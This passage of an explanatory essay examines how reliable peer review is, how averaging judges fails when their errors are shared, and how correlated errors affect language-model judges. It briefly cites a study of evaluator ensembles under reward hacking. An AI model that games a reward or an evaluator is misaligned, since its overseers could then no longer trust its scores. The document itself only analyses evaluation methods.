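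After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers in charge of the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the replies, the senior reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right. The replies covered about half of the 203 disputed papers, and the reviewers who answered may have been more careful than those who didn't. In some cases, one committee knew something the other didn't, because it had found an incorrect proof or close earlier work. Averaging the two committees' scores would partly cancel what the better-informed one had found.

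Authors' rankings of their own work also point to honest differences of opinion. When co-authors ranked the NeurIPS submissions they had written together, they disagreed about a third of the time on which of two papers was better, and they are unlikely to have misread their own papers. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because specialists notice more of the issues on which informed people differ.

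Harnad argues that some disagreement is healthy for science, and that Cole and his co-authors were wrong to treat it as randomness. Whether a model that imitates reviewers should average out their disagreement depends on its goal. If the goal is to predict which results will replicate, a reviewer who puts too much weight on novelty makes worse predictions. If the goal is to decide which research deserves support, there may be no correct weight for novelty. A model that averages the reviewers then produces a compromise between their values, and calling it more accurate than any one reviewer would assume that a correct weighting exists.

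### Whether the scores predict anything

Noisy scores can still contain useful information. Cortes and Lawrence checked this by looking up the citation counts of NeurIPS 2014 submissions seven years after the conference. They used the logarithm of each count so that a few famous papers would not dominate. Citations reflect the community's judgment of a paper, not the outcome of its research, and acceptance at a conference may attract them.

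| Score | Papers | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accepted | 0.05 |
| Quality | Rejected | 0.22 |
| Likely impact | Accepted | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence | Accepted | 0.25 |

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Some of this contrast arises because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to find in a narrow range. If scores were equally informative at every level, a correlation of 0.22 between scores and citations among the rejected three quarters would imply one of about 0.15 among the accepted quarter. The observed correlation among accepted papers was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so it is still lower than expected. The rejected group is also incomplete, since Cortes and Lawrence could find only 680 of the 1,264 papers, and the missing ones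 probably had few citations. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

The impact score is the closest of these measures to research judgment, because reviewers had to judge whether a paper was different enough to have a major effect on some part of the field. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.27 for impact and 0.55 for quality, although the impact question allowed only two answers, which lowers correlations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations best. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that this confidence reflects how clearly the paper was written.

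*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* also found more agreement about weak applications. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. But if reviewers rarely give top scores, they will agree more often about the rest by chance alone.

The largest dispute concerns NIH grants. Li and Agha (2015) studied about 130,000 funded NIH grants. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, they found that grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents. Many people took this as vindicating peer review. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded nearly the opposite. They kept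 only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better (lower is better), because NIH now seldom funds grants outside that range.

Among the grants Fang and colleagues studied, the percentile score explained only about 1% of the variance in citations. When one grant came from the more cited half and another from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations. Grants with scores of 2 or better produced more citations than the rest, but for scores between 3 and 20 there was little relation between score and citations.

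Both results can be true, because scores can be related to average outcomes across many grants and still be almost useless for telling which of two good proposals will do better. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each percentile point corresponded to 9.6 fewer citations on average. On that trend, a grant at the 5th percentile would get about 96 more citations than one at the 15th, in a group where the typical grant got 128. Some of the trend comes from the few best scores, so the difference in the middle of the range is probably smaller. Even a modest average advantage could matter to an agency that funds thousands of grants.

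Fang and colleagues add that part of the correlation may not come from the reviewers' insight. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the score cutoff for funding became stricter, so newer grants had both better scores and more citations. Grants with poor scores also often received smaller budgets. Fame may explain some of the top-scoring grants' success, since well-known scientists can attract both good scores and citations.

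Neither analysis includes rejected applications, because most of that research never produced results to count without funding. Excluding them limits the range of scores, as in the NeurIPS data, and distorts the comparison at the lower end. When NIH funds an application despite a poor score, somebody at the agency has presumably seen merit the reviewers missed. The poorly scored grants in the data may therefore be better than most applications with such scores, which would make the reviewers look less perceptive than they were.

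### What an imitator could gain

The ICCs put a limit on how much noise removal can achieve. Suppose a single reviewer's scores have a correlation of v with the criterion, and that whatever separates the reviewers from each other is unrelated to it. A model that recovered exactly what the reviewers have in common would then reach a correlation of

v / √ICC

With an ICC of 0.34, a model that removed all the noise from reviewers' scores would have a correlation with the criterion 1.7 times that of a single reviewer. This would raise a correlation of 0.3 to 0.51, but a correlation of 0.05 only to 0.09, and a correlation of zero would stay at zero. Averaging a panel's scores achieves part of this improvement without a model.

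The evidence suggests that v is above zero for research as a whole, mostly because reviewers can recognise weak work. It is much smaller, perhaps close to zero, among strong proposals, which are the ones a funder or a research lab usually has to choose between. That estimate is based on citations. Reviewers' tastes may influence both citations and scores, so the correlation with research outcomes could be lower.

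A model will also look more dependable than reviewers whether or not it is more accurate. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models agreed with each other more than human committees do, especially when the models came from the same family. But agreement is not enough to show accuracy. In an extreme example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that accepted papers based on their number of references would agree perfectly.

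## What averaging can remove when judges share errors

In the invented panel, averaging the three reviewers' scores removed every error except the preference for fashionable proposals, which all three shared. Most real errors are partly shared, and the more strongly the judges' errors correlate, the less averaging removes.

### The average of correlated judges

Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Taking the mean divides the sum by n, and so its variance by n²:

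Var(mean error) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding judges shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. Independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n, so n correlated judges are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
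| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten judges is as accurate as averaging about 2.7 independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise that number above 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

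A panel can also become more consistent without becoming much less biased. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers twelve evaluators whose training is so similar that their biases correlate at 0.9, while their occasion noise is independent. Averaging their judgments cuts the noise to 0.29 of a single evaluator's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

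The formula leaves out any error that is the same on every case. If all judges score every proposal five points too high, the average is also five points too high, but the ranking is still correct.

### Majority votes

The classic result for votes is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It applies when voters choose between two answers, vote independently, and are each right with the same probability above one half. The probability that the majority is correct then rises with the size of the group and approaches 1.

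Experts who look at the same evidence violate the independence condition. Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the accuracy of a growing jury then approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. For example, suppose the evidence points to the right answer on 80% of questions, and each expert reads it correctly 70% of the time. A single expert is right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), while the accuracy of a growing jury approaches 80%.

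| Number of experts | Accuracy of the majority, independent votes | Accuracy of the majority, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 11 | 80% | 75% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann explain why no choice of assumptions justifies the original conclusion. Votes may be independent once the evidence is held fixed, but then voters are no longer competent on every question. If a security camera has filmed a murderer who looks exactly like an innocent defendant, most jurors will get that case wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that if voters are competent on most questions but not all, larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off below 1.

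Deference has a similar effect. Suppose voters would each be right 60% of the time if they voted independently, but each has a 20% chance of copying a prominent colleague who is also right 60% of the time. When the colleague is wrong, each of the others has only a 48% chance of voting correctly (0.8 × 0.6), so the majority of a large group is almost always wrong too. The majority is then right about 60% of the time, no more often than the colleague alone. By a formula that Dietrich and Spiekermann report, this happens whenever the chance of copying exceeds one in six.

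### An imitator with unlimited data

An imitator that learns the experts' mean score removes the same errors as averaging does. With unlimited cases and unlimited experts, what remains is

prediction = truth + shared error

If the experts' errors correlate at 0.3, such a model still removes 70% of the variance of a typical expert's error. When all the experts are about equally accurate, that is enough for transcendence. An expert whose error variance is below 30% of the typical figure would still beat the model, and training on more experts from the same population would not change that.

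### Why agreement is not accuracy

The correlation ρ is between judges' errors, so researchers can calculate it only if they know the right answers. They usually have the intraclass correlation instead, which counts shared errors as signal.

Take the average of 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found for a single journal reviewer. If the scores have a total variance of 1, reviewers have 0.34 of it in common and differ on the other 0.66. Let T be the part that comes from true merit. If shared error is unrelated to merit, the average score of n reviewers correlates with merit at

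validity = √T / √(0.34 + 0.66/n)

The first three rows of the table give this validity for different values of T.

| | 1 reviewer | 3 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared error (T = 0.34) | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Half of the common part is error (T = 0.17) | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Nine tenths of it is error (T = 0.034) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
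| Correlation between two panels of this size, in all three cases | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Averaging ten reviewers multiplies validity by about 1.6 in every row, already close to the maximum of 1.7. Shared error determines how high the validity ends up. Two panels of a hundred would agree almost perfectly in all three cases, so their agreement could not show which case was the real one. (The last row may be slightly optimistic. Arbuzov calculates that an intraclass correlation of 0.34 implies correlations of 0.61 to 0.67 between panels of three or four, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 measured at NeurIPS.)

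Shared error can make reviewers seem better when they are judged by their agreement, even as their scores become less accurate. Suppose merit contributes a variance of 0.17 to the scores in a field and noise contributes 0.66. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement, is 0.17/0.83 = 0.20, and one reviewer's validity, the correlation between score and merit, is 0.45. If a fashion in the field then adds a shared error with a variance of 0.17, the intraclass correlation rises to 0.34 while validity falls to 0.41.

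### What ratings alone cannot reveal

More sophisticated statistics do not solve this problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this with a substitution. If we add any amount h to an item's true quality and subtract h from every judge's error, each score stays the same because it is the sum of the two. The disagreements between judges therefore stay the same too.

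The three invented reviewers gave the first proposal 65, 43 and 48, an average of 52. Those scores fit a proposal that deserves 52 and reviewers with no shared prejudice just as well as they fit a proposal that deserves 60 and a shared prejudice that lowers every score by 8 points. Adding a thousand more reviewers with the same prejudice would only give a more precise estimate of the 52.

Yes-or-no verdicts have the same limitation, with one exception. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave language models pairs of opposite claims, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows the right answer. But if both accept only the false claim, their verdicts look the same as correct ones. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that a typical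 pair of models jointly accepted were false, but contradictions alone could prove only 2–11% false.

Finding the errors that all the judges share requires information from outside the panel. But if the outside measure is noisy, its noise looks like a shared error. For example, when a good paper gets few citations by bad luck, all of its reviewers seem too generous. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors would solve this, because only the judges' real errors appear in both comparisons. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

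### Giving reliable judges more weight

If some judges are better than others, a weighted average can be more accurate than a simple one. For independent votes between two equally likely answers, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one judge of the first kind should outvote five of the second.

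In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the judges' reliability without knowing any right answers. In its usual form it works like this:

1. Take the majority's verdict on each case as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each judge with these answers to estimate how often that judge makes each kind of mistake.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the judges who seem more reliable.
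4. Repeat the last two steps until the answers settle.

Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, point out that related models have a second solution that fits the ratings just as well but reverses every answer, so that the good judges appear to be the bad ones. Starting from the majority vote, as the first step does, is a way to avoid this. On most of their six datasets, estimates of ability made this way closely tracked estimates made with the right answers. But where most judges share an error, starting from the majority vote makes the method treat the few who got those cases right as unreliable and give them less weight than a simple average would.

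Newer methods estimate reliability while training the model. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, fine-tune a language model, meaning that they train an existing model further, on labels from many annotators. For a question with K possible labels, they assume that annotator i gives label y with probability

βᵢ · P(y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

where P(y) is the model's own prediction and βᵢ is the annotator's expertise. An annotator with a β of 1 labels as the model predicts, and one with a β of 0 guesses. Training adjusts the model and all the β values together, so annotators whose labels fit no learnable pattern lose influence. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this one works even when each item has only one label.

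On three datasets with real annotators of mixed quality, the method beat the best alternative in all 12 configurations, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The team had filled its training sets with the most and least reliable annotators, so telling them apart could help more than it would in an ordinary panel. In the simulated tests, even the "systematic" mistakes differed between annotators. If all the annotators made the same mistake, the method would rate them as highly expert.

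### Choosing judges who err differently

Another approach is to lower ρ by choosing judges with different weaknesses, even if that means adding a less accurate judge. Suppose two judges each have an error variance of 1 and their errors correlate at 0.8. Their average has a variance of 0.9, only slightly lower than either judge's alone. Replacing the second judge with one whose error variance is 1.4, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the first's, reduces the variance of the average to (1 + 1.4)/4 = 0.6.

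*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) makes the same argument for groups of language models. Picking the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent, but when errors correlate, a more varied group with lower average accuracy can correctly answer questions that the top models all get wrong. The paper also derives a lower bound on the error that holds however many models are added.

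Averaging the ratings of a varied panel removes only the errors its judges don't share. If the judges come from several schools of thought, averaging removes the prejudices peculiar to each school but keeps any mistaken belief they all share. Ratings alone don't reveal shared errors, so whoever picks the panel has to guess which judges err differently or test them on cases with known answers. Picking judges because they disagree a lot could fill the panel with judges whose ratings contain a lot of random error.

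### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes a minority knows the right answer and also knows that most people will answer differently. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses this to find right answers that lose a vote. Its method asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

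Suppose 60% of reviewers believe that a laboratory test in a proposal works, while 40% have heard that it gives false results. The believers expect little dissent and predict that 90% of reviewers will say it works. The informed reviewers know that many others have not heard about the false results, and predict 70%. The average prediction is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%. Only 60% actually say that the test works, so "works" is less popular than predicted. "Does not work" is more popular than predicted, at 40% against 18%, so the rule picks it even though it is the minority's answer.

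According to MIT News, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence, across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. Confidence is less useful here because the believers in the example have no reason to doubt themselves.

Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for panel decisions about scientific merit. Review records do not normally include predictions of what other reviewers will say, so a funder would have to start collecting them before a model could learn from them. The rule also needs at least one reviewer to know the truth. If no reviewer has heard about the false results, everybody says the test works, and that answer is at least as popular as predicted.

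### Language models that fail together

A laboratory could train or prompt several language models to judge research and average their verdicts, hoping that different companies' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

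Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 examples. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise that number above about 2.6.

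| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority of the nine models | 72.0% |
| Best single model | 71.8% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7% |
| Votes weighted by measured accuracy | 72.2% |
| Majority, if the errors were independent | About 94% |

Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

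The right answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the effective number was also about 2 on a test with fixed right answers. But using the majority view as the right answer makes Kohli's comparison with people less informative. Ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, but this test does not count an error that most people make.

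Majority voting failed even more clearly in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which model to trust on each question.

Mixing model families helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs of models from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another type of classifier, the share was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Even if their errors were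 independent, two models that each accept a fifth of all false claims would both accept 4% of them by chance, and only greater accuracy can reduce that.

Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It understates the accuracy of stronger models because it cannot credit a right answer that it would have missed. If a model avoided its teachers' errors, a judge that still made them would therefore score it too low.

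## Evidence that scientists share errors

The calculations above show how much damage shared errors would do, but not how common they are among scientists. Direct evidence would be several scientists' judgments of the same work that were all wrong in the same direction when checked against something other than scientific opinion at the time. This check is rarely possible, because scientists abandon many rejected proposals and studies of finished papers usually rely on citations, which also reflect scientists' opinions.

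A randomised experiment can show that reviewers share an error even when nobody knows the right verdict on a manuscript. If two groups of reviewers read the same manuscript and only the author's name differs, the manuscript's merit is the same for both groups. If their average verdicts are far apart, at least one average must be wrong, and adding more reviewers to the group that produced it would not correct it.

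### A famous name on the same paper

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) ran such an experiment in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university and had 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation named no author. These reviewers then received a manuscript that named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither.

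The first column of figures shows how many reviewers recommended rejection. The other two follow from it if reviewers vote independently.

| Name on the manuscript | Single reviewer rejects | Majority of 3 rejects | Majority of 11 rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 72% | 86% |
| None | 48% | 47% | 45% |
| Smith | 23% | 13% | 2% |

Taking a majority vote increases the effect of the author's name. A single reviewer is 43 percentage points more likely to reject the paper under Inoua's name than under Smith's, and a majority of eleven reviewers is 84 points more likely to reject it. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions.

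An effect this large could produce considerable agreement by itself. If a journal received papers of equal merit, half from authors like Smith and half from authors like Inoua, two reviewers' votes on the same paper would correlate at about 0.19. That is slightly more than the average kappa of 0.17 that Bornmann and colleagues found for journal reviewers.

Few pairs of authors differ as much as these two, and the experiment used only one paper. Reviewers who accepted an invitation that already named Inoua were also more lenient, which offset much of his disadvantage. A reviewer might reasonably treat a laureate's name as evidence about parts of a paper that are hard to check. But reviewers who do this all rely on the same evidence, so when it misleads one, it probably misleads the rest.

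### Hiding authors' names

Evidence from larger sets of papers is similar but less dramatic. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. Four people reviewed each paper, two who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for those from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies. A 40% chance of a positive recommendation without the names would rise to 52% for a paper by a famous author and 58% for one from a top company.

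Some of that difference may come from who reviewed which papers. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who could see authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers and favored those from top institutions.

Other experiments had mixed results. Okike and colleagues wrote a fake manuscript and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. The 119 reviewers were more favorable when they could see the names. But in Blank's experiment with 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review*, hiding the names made no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions. Authors at mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were. In a study by Fisher and colleagues, more productive authors received higher ratings when reviewers couldn't see their names.

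*Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) used the reviews of 5,027 submissions to examine what changed when the ICLR conference began hiding authors' names in 2018. Scores fell for the third of papers with the most-cited authors and did not change significantly for the rest. Reviewers of the same paper also disagreed more than they had the year before, because they no longer had a cue they had all used.

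The reviewers' judgments may still have become more accurate. Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 received fewer citations over two years than those it rejected in 2017, which suggests that reviewers rejected fewer good papers. However, this compares two different years, and authors also changed when they put papers online. In 2017, 12% of papers went online after the decision, compared with 55% in 2018. Sun and colleagues add that anonymous review might instead be harsher on novel work, which tends to collect citations slowly.

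A model trained on reviews by people who saw the authors' names will learn to prefer famous authors if its input includes those names. If the input leaves them out, the extra points for fame act as random noise and should mostly average away, as long as the model can't infer who wrote each paper. But it may be able to. Tomkins and colleagues cite software by Hill and Provost that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier publications.

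### Novel proposals

Hiding names does not prevent errors that come from the idea itself. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) is the most careful study of these errors. The researchers worked with a medical school awarding seed grants for research on endocrine-related disease, and collected 150 short proposals. Each of 142 senior and junior faculty members scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, for a total of 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

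A librarian tagged each proposal with the standard keywords of PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, and the researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in an earlier paper. With other features held constant, moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

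The evaluators gave novel proposals lower scores on average, but those scores were no more spread out than the scores for other proposals. A shared error would produce this pattern. If the evaluators had merely found novel proposals harder to judge, their scores should have varied more, with some too high and some too low. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that if evaluators do undervalue novel work, "no amount of aggregation and averaging" can fix it.

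The penalty would account for about 9% of the variance in scores if it were linear, while all differences between proposals together explain 26%. If the whole penalty were a mistake, it could make up about a third of what the evaluators agreed on. The true share is uncertain, partly because the relationship isn't linear.

The study can't show whether the penalty for novelty is a mistake, because it has no measure of how good the proposals were. The researchers accept that novel proposals may have had lower expected results. They could assign evaluators at random, but not novelty, so they controlled for the applicant's publication record, the topic and the proposal's length, among other things. Their estimate of the penalty uses only the 689 scores for proposals from within the university, because they lacked the necessary background data on the other applicants.

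Their other main finding is that evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal's topic scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. This finding is better supported, because random assignment makes the effect causal. The researchers think that specialists notice more problems. If so, outsiders miss some of the same flaws, and adding more outsiders to a panel won't reveal those that only a specialist can see. Ranking the proposals by the closest evaluators' scores alone moved the average proposal by 32 places out of 150, although some of this movement is noise, since that ranking uses fewer scores.

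Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tracked citations of 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They counted an article as novel if it combined earlier knowledge in new ways. Novel articles tended to gain recognition late and were less likely to be among the most cited in their first few years. They also appeared in journals with lower impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) than the researchers expected.

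This is closer to evidence of error than a low score is, because the same community later changed its mind in a consistent direction. The later judgment is still an opinion, but it comes from people who have seen what the work led to. A model trained on early citations would learn the earlier judgment.

Reviewers do not penalise novelty everywhere. *Is novel research worth doing?* found little connection between novelty and reviewers' recommendations at 49 journals. The exception was physics journals, where reviewers preferred papers that combined some unusual elements with many familiar ones. Reviewers may treat papers differently from grant proposals because a paper already contains results, so they no longer have to guess whether an unusual idea will work, and because many failed ideas never become papers.

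### Papers that journals turned away

The best-known list of highly cited papers that journals rejected comes from Siler, Lee and Bero, who followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The three journals published 62 of them, and another 757 eventually appeared elsewhere. The journals rejected the 14 papers that went on to receive the most citations but accepted the 15th most cited.

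These rejections do not necessarily show a collective error, because choosing at random would have done about as well. The journals accepted 7.6% of the 819 manuscripts that were eventually published somewhere. Random selection at that rate would have accepted about one of the top 15 on average and rejected all of the top 14 about a third of the time. Editors turned down 12 of the top 15 without sending them to reviewers, which is also close to what chance would give, since they did the same, at one journal or another, to 77% of all the manuscripts. Some of the rejections may also have been sensible, because a general medical journal can turn down an excellent biotechnology paper that has little to do with its readers' work.

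Editors and reviewers therefore couldn't identify future successes, but the result gives no sign that they were prejudiced against them. For a model that pools their judgments, this is hardly better than prejudice, because if nobody can see what makes a paper exceptional, everybody underrates it and the average rating is too low as well.

Below the very top, reviewers had some ability to predict which papers would be cited. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, reports that among 89 manuscripts that the journals reviewed and rejected, those with better reviews later received more citations, though the correlation was weak. Among 40 accepted manuscripts, it was too weak to distinguish from noise. Card and DellaVigna found a clearer relationship in about 30,000 submissions to four top economics journals, including among the papers those journals rejected. Teplitskiy and Bakanic found no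 significant relationship in 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s. Only about 20% of the positive comments in those reviews and 6% of the negative ones concerned the choice of topic, so the reviewers may hardly have been trying to judge importance.

Funders rarely find out what their rejected proposals would have produced, but the 2009 US economic stimulus gave NIH $1.7 billion for projects it would normally have turned down. Clancy reports that Park, Lee and Kim compared these with projects NIH had funded in the usual way. The normally funded projects produced 13% more publications. They also had a 7% chance of producing a paper among the most cited 5% in the comparison, against 4% for the stimulus projects. So the reviewers' shared judgment contained real information about proposals below the funding line and was not merely a shared mistake.

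Other journals appear to miss fewer highly cited papers. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that articles in a journal of social simulation had an average of 34.4 citations, while manuscripts the journal had rejected that later appeared in other journals had an average of 13.7. But acceptance itself affects citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* explains that researchers cite prominent journals more readily, reviewers' comments can improve a paper, and rejected papers come out later. The first effect makes any leading journal's choices look better, so it is more striking that the three medical journals missed the most-cited papers.

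### Fields after a leading scientist dies

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this claim in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and the small subfields in which each had recently published. They then compared changes in these subfields after the scientist's death with changes in similar subfields whose leading scientist lived.

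The number of papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. The table divides the non-collaborators' papers by how many citations they eventually received compared with all biomedical papers from the same year.

| Eventual citations | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
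| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

(The changes in the first three rows are within the margin of error.)

Most of the new authors came from outside the subfield. They worked on its mainstream questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere and mostly did not cite the dead scientist's work. Apparently, good research could have been done earlier, but few people attempted it while the leading scientist was alive.

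It is less clear that anyone had misjudged the opportunity. Outsiders may have recognised it all along and stayed away because they expected a hostile reception. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leading scientists had used their control of funding or journals to keep outsiders out. The leading scientists' collaborators may have had more influence. In a subsample of the most eminent scientists' fields, papers by outsiders rose by 14% where relatively few collaborators had served on NIH review panels, and did not rise where more had, though the second estimate is very imprecise.

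Science as a whole did not clearly gain either. The outsiders' total output did not increase, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other fields. The leading scientists had presumably also started good lines of research earlier in their careers.

Research that nobody attempts leaves no reviews for a model to learn from. If outsiders never submit the proposals that a field's leaders would dislike, the training data contains neither the proposals nor the mistaken judgments they would have received. The model has to extend the field's views to kinds of cases it has never seen.

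### When caution is correct

Reviewers can be right to rate unusual ideas low even though some of those ideas turn out to be very successful. Suppose 20 unusual proposals each have a 1-in-20 chance of producing a result worth 100 and otherwise produce nothing, while a conventional proposal reliably produces a result worth 8. Each unusual proposal is worth 5 on average, so reviewers are right to score all 20 below the conventional one. If one succeeds, its low score will look like a serious mistake in hindsight.

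Famous rejections are therefore poor evidence of shared error. Stronger evidence would be that novel work does better on average than conventional work that received the same scores. The data from 49 journals come close to showing this. Reviewers' recommendations barely depended on novelty, but the more novel papers received slightly more citations in their first year, so reviewers seem to have undervalued them a little. The eventual gap may be larger, since novel papers also tend to gain recognition late. However, this result applies only to ideas that had already worked well enough to become papers, while proposals also include ideas that will fail.

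The answer also depends on what a funder wants. *Does peer review choose the best science?* notes that research often produces many minor contributions and few breakthroughs. A funder that mostly cares about breakthroughs might prefer the 20 risky proposals even if their average value is lower. In the grant experiment, evaluators gave a single score for likely impact, so they couldn't indicate that a proposal would probably fail but could be extremely important. A model trained to predict such scores can't learn from them which proposals fit that description.

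All of these comparisons are less certain because they rely on citations. Clancy regards citations as a very noisy measure of a paper's value, and this noise makes reviewers look less perceptive than they are. Citations can also contain the same errors as the reviews. If a whole field overrates a fashionable topic, papers on that topic get both good reviews and many citations, so the shared error counts as successful prediction.

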